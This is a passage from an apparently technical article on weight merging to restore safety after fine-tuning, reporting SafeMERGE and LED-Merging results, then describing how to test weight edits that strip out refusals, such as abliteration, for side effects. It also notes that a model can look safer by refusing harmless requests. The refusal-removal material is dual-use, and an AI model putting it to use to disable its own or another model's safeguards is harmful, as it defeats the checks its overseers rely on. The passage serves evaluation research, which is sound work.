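Merging can also protect other behaviors by restoring or leaving out only the parts of a model that cause the problem. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to repair chat models that became less safe after fine-tuning on math or medical questions.

One method first subtracts the base model's weights from the chat model's, layer by layer, to show how each layer changed when developers turned the base model into a safe assistant. It then uses cosine similarity to measure how closely each layer's fine-tuning update lines up with that change. If the similarity falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the method averages the layer's update with one from a model trained on safe answers. The other layers keep their fine-tuning.

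For comparison, they also chose layers by how far the weights had moved instead of by direction. The table gives the percentage of math problems solved, then the percentage of harmful replies on a safety test.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 73.8, 11.3 | 58.4, 18.2 |
| After math training | 78.2, 28.3 | 70.1, 25.3 |
| Repaired, layers chosen by distance | 42.1, 17.4 | 45.3, 15.8 |
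| Repaired, layers chosen by direction | 78.5, 8.8 | 72.9, 8.2 |

Choosing by direction kept the gains in math and made both models safer than their originals. Choosing by distance lowered math scores by 25 to 36 points and removed less of the harm, though a different cutoff might have done less damage. Distance doesn't show the direction of a change, which also limits KL divergence as a guard.

Scores on general knowledge and instruction following stayed within half a point of the original models' scores, and a second safety classifier showed the same trends. The main results include no tests of truthfulness, flattery or refusals of harmless requests. The lack of a refusal test matters most here, because a model can become safer than its original by refusing more requests of every kind.

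In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to keep the parents' changes from overlapping. For each parent, they estimate how important each weight is to that parent's task by multiplying the weight by its gradient. They keep the weights that rank high in both the base model and the fine-tuned one, then drop any that are important to more than one parent.

In a merge of a Mistral chat model with a math model, dropping the shared weights cut the success rate of harmful requests from 63.0% to 16.0%, but it also cut the GSM8K score from 72.9% to 50.3%. The chat parent scored 50.2%, so the merged model gained almost nothing from its math parent on this test, though it kept some of the gain on harder problems. In a similar Llama-3 merge, both parents solved about 80% of the GSM8K problems and the merged model solved 49.9%, though the other merging methods also lost 20 points or more.

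Ma and colleagues describe the method as preserving most of the parents' skills, but these results don't support that. The results do show that the weights shared by the two tasks matter to both. The main results cover harmful requests, math and code, but not truthfulness, flattery or refusals of harmless requests.

As a control, they selected weights at random, but the merged model could no longer follow instructions, so they left out its safety scores. They did the same with merges from other methods that answered almost nothing, because a broken model can look very safe.

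### How to test a search for side effects

In a good test of the search method, the developer would run the whole search about ten times with different random seeds and keep each winner. Results vary too much from run to run for a single winner to show what the method usually does.

Each winner needs two comparisons. The first is with the original model on the same questions, because pairing the answers makes the test much more precise. With scores near 50%, the difference between the two models' scores has a standard error of 2.5 points if each model answers a separate set of 800 questions. If both answer the same 800 questions and disagree on a tenth of them, the standard error falls to about 1.1 points.

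The second comparison is with a random edit, which serves as a control, like Minnesota's unselected cows. For an abliterated model, the edit removes a random direction from the same layers, and for a merge, it is a candidate picked at random from the pool. A random direction may hardly affect the model, while random changes to many weights may break it. The developer should therefore use two sets of random edits, one that changes the weights by the same amount as the winner and one scaled to produce the same KL divergence. Any side effect that the random edits also produce comes from disturbing the model, not from removing refusals.

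Comparing ten winners with ten random edits is enough to detect a moderate side effect. If individual models have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, as in the earlier example with 200 merges, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.6 points. A rise of 4.9 points in falsehoods would be easy to distinguish from chance. With five of each, the standard error would be 2.3 points, and the same rise would be borderline.

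The developer should also sort the behaviors into three groups before starting: the target trait, the guarded traits, and the held-out traits. The search scores only the first two groups, and the developer doesn't check the held-out traits until every winner is final. If the guarded traits hold steady while the held-out traits move more than they do in searches without the guard, the guard has shifted the side effects onto the held-out traits. If the developer checks the held-out traits early and reruns the search, those traits become guarded ones, and the final test needs new held-out traits. With 20 held-out traits, about one will look significant at the 5% level by chance, so surprising results need confirmation on new winners.

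The developer should test all models with the same prompts, chat template, software, numerical precision and sampling settings. The developer should also read the exact text that reaches each model, since an outdated template nearly spoiled Fafuła's stock experiment. Changing the software can change the scores slightly. The Qwen3.5-27B tester saw this after switching programs and reran all three versions in one session.

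Researchers should also compare methods at equal refusal rates, because an edit that barely reduces refusals will usually have few side effects. One way is to save each edit at several strengths and report the side effects when the model refuses, say, 50%, 20% and 5% of the test prompts. Someone should also read a sample of the replies to check that the model actually answers the prompts it doesn't refuse.

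The testing needn't cost much. Scoring the three versions of Qwen3.5-27B on TruthfulQA took 21 minutes and $1.20 of rented computing. At that price, scoring ten winners, twenty random edits and the original would cost about $12. Tests in which the model writes long answers and another model grades them would cost more, as would running the search ten times.
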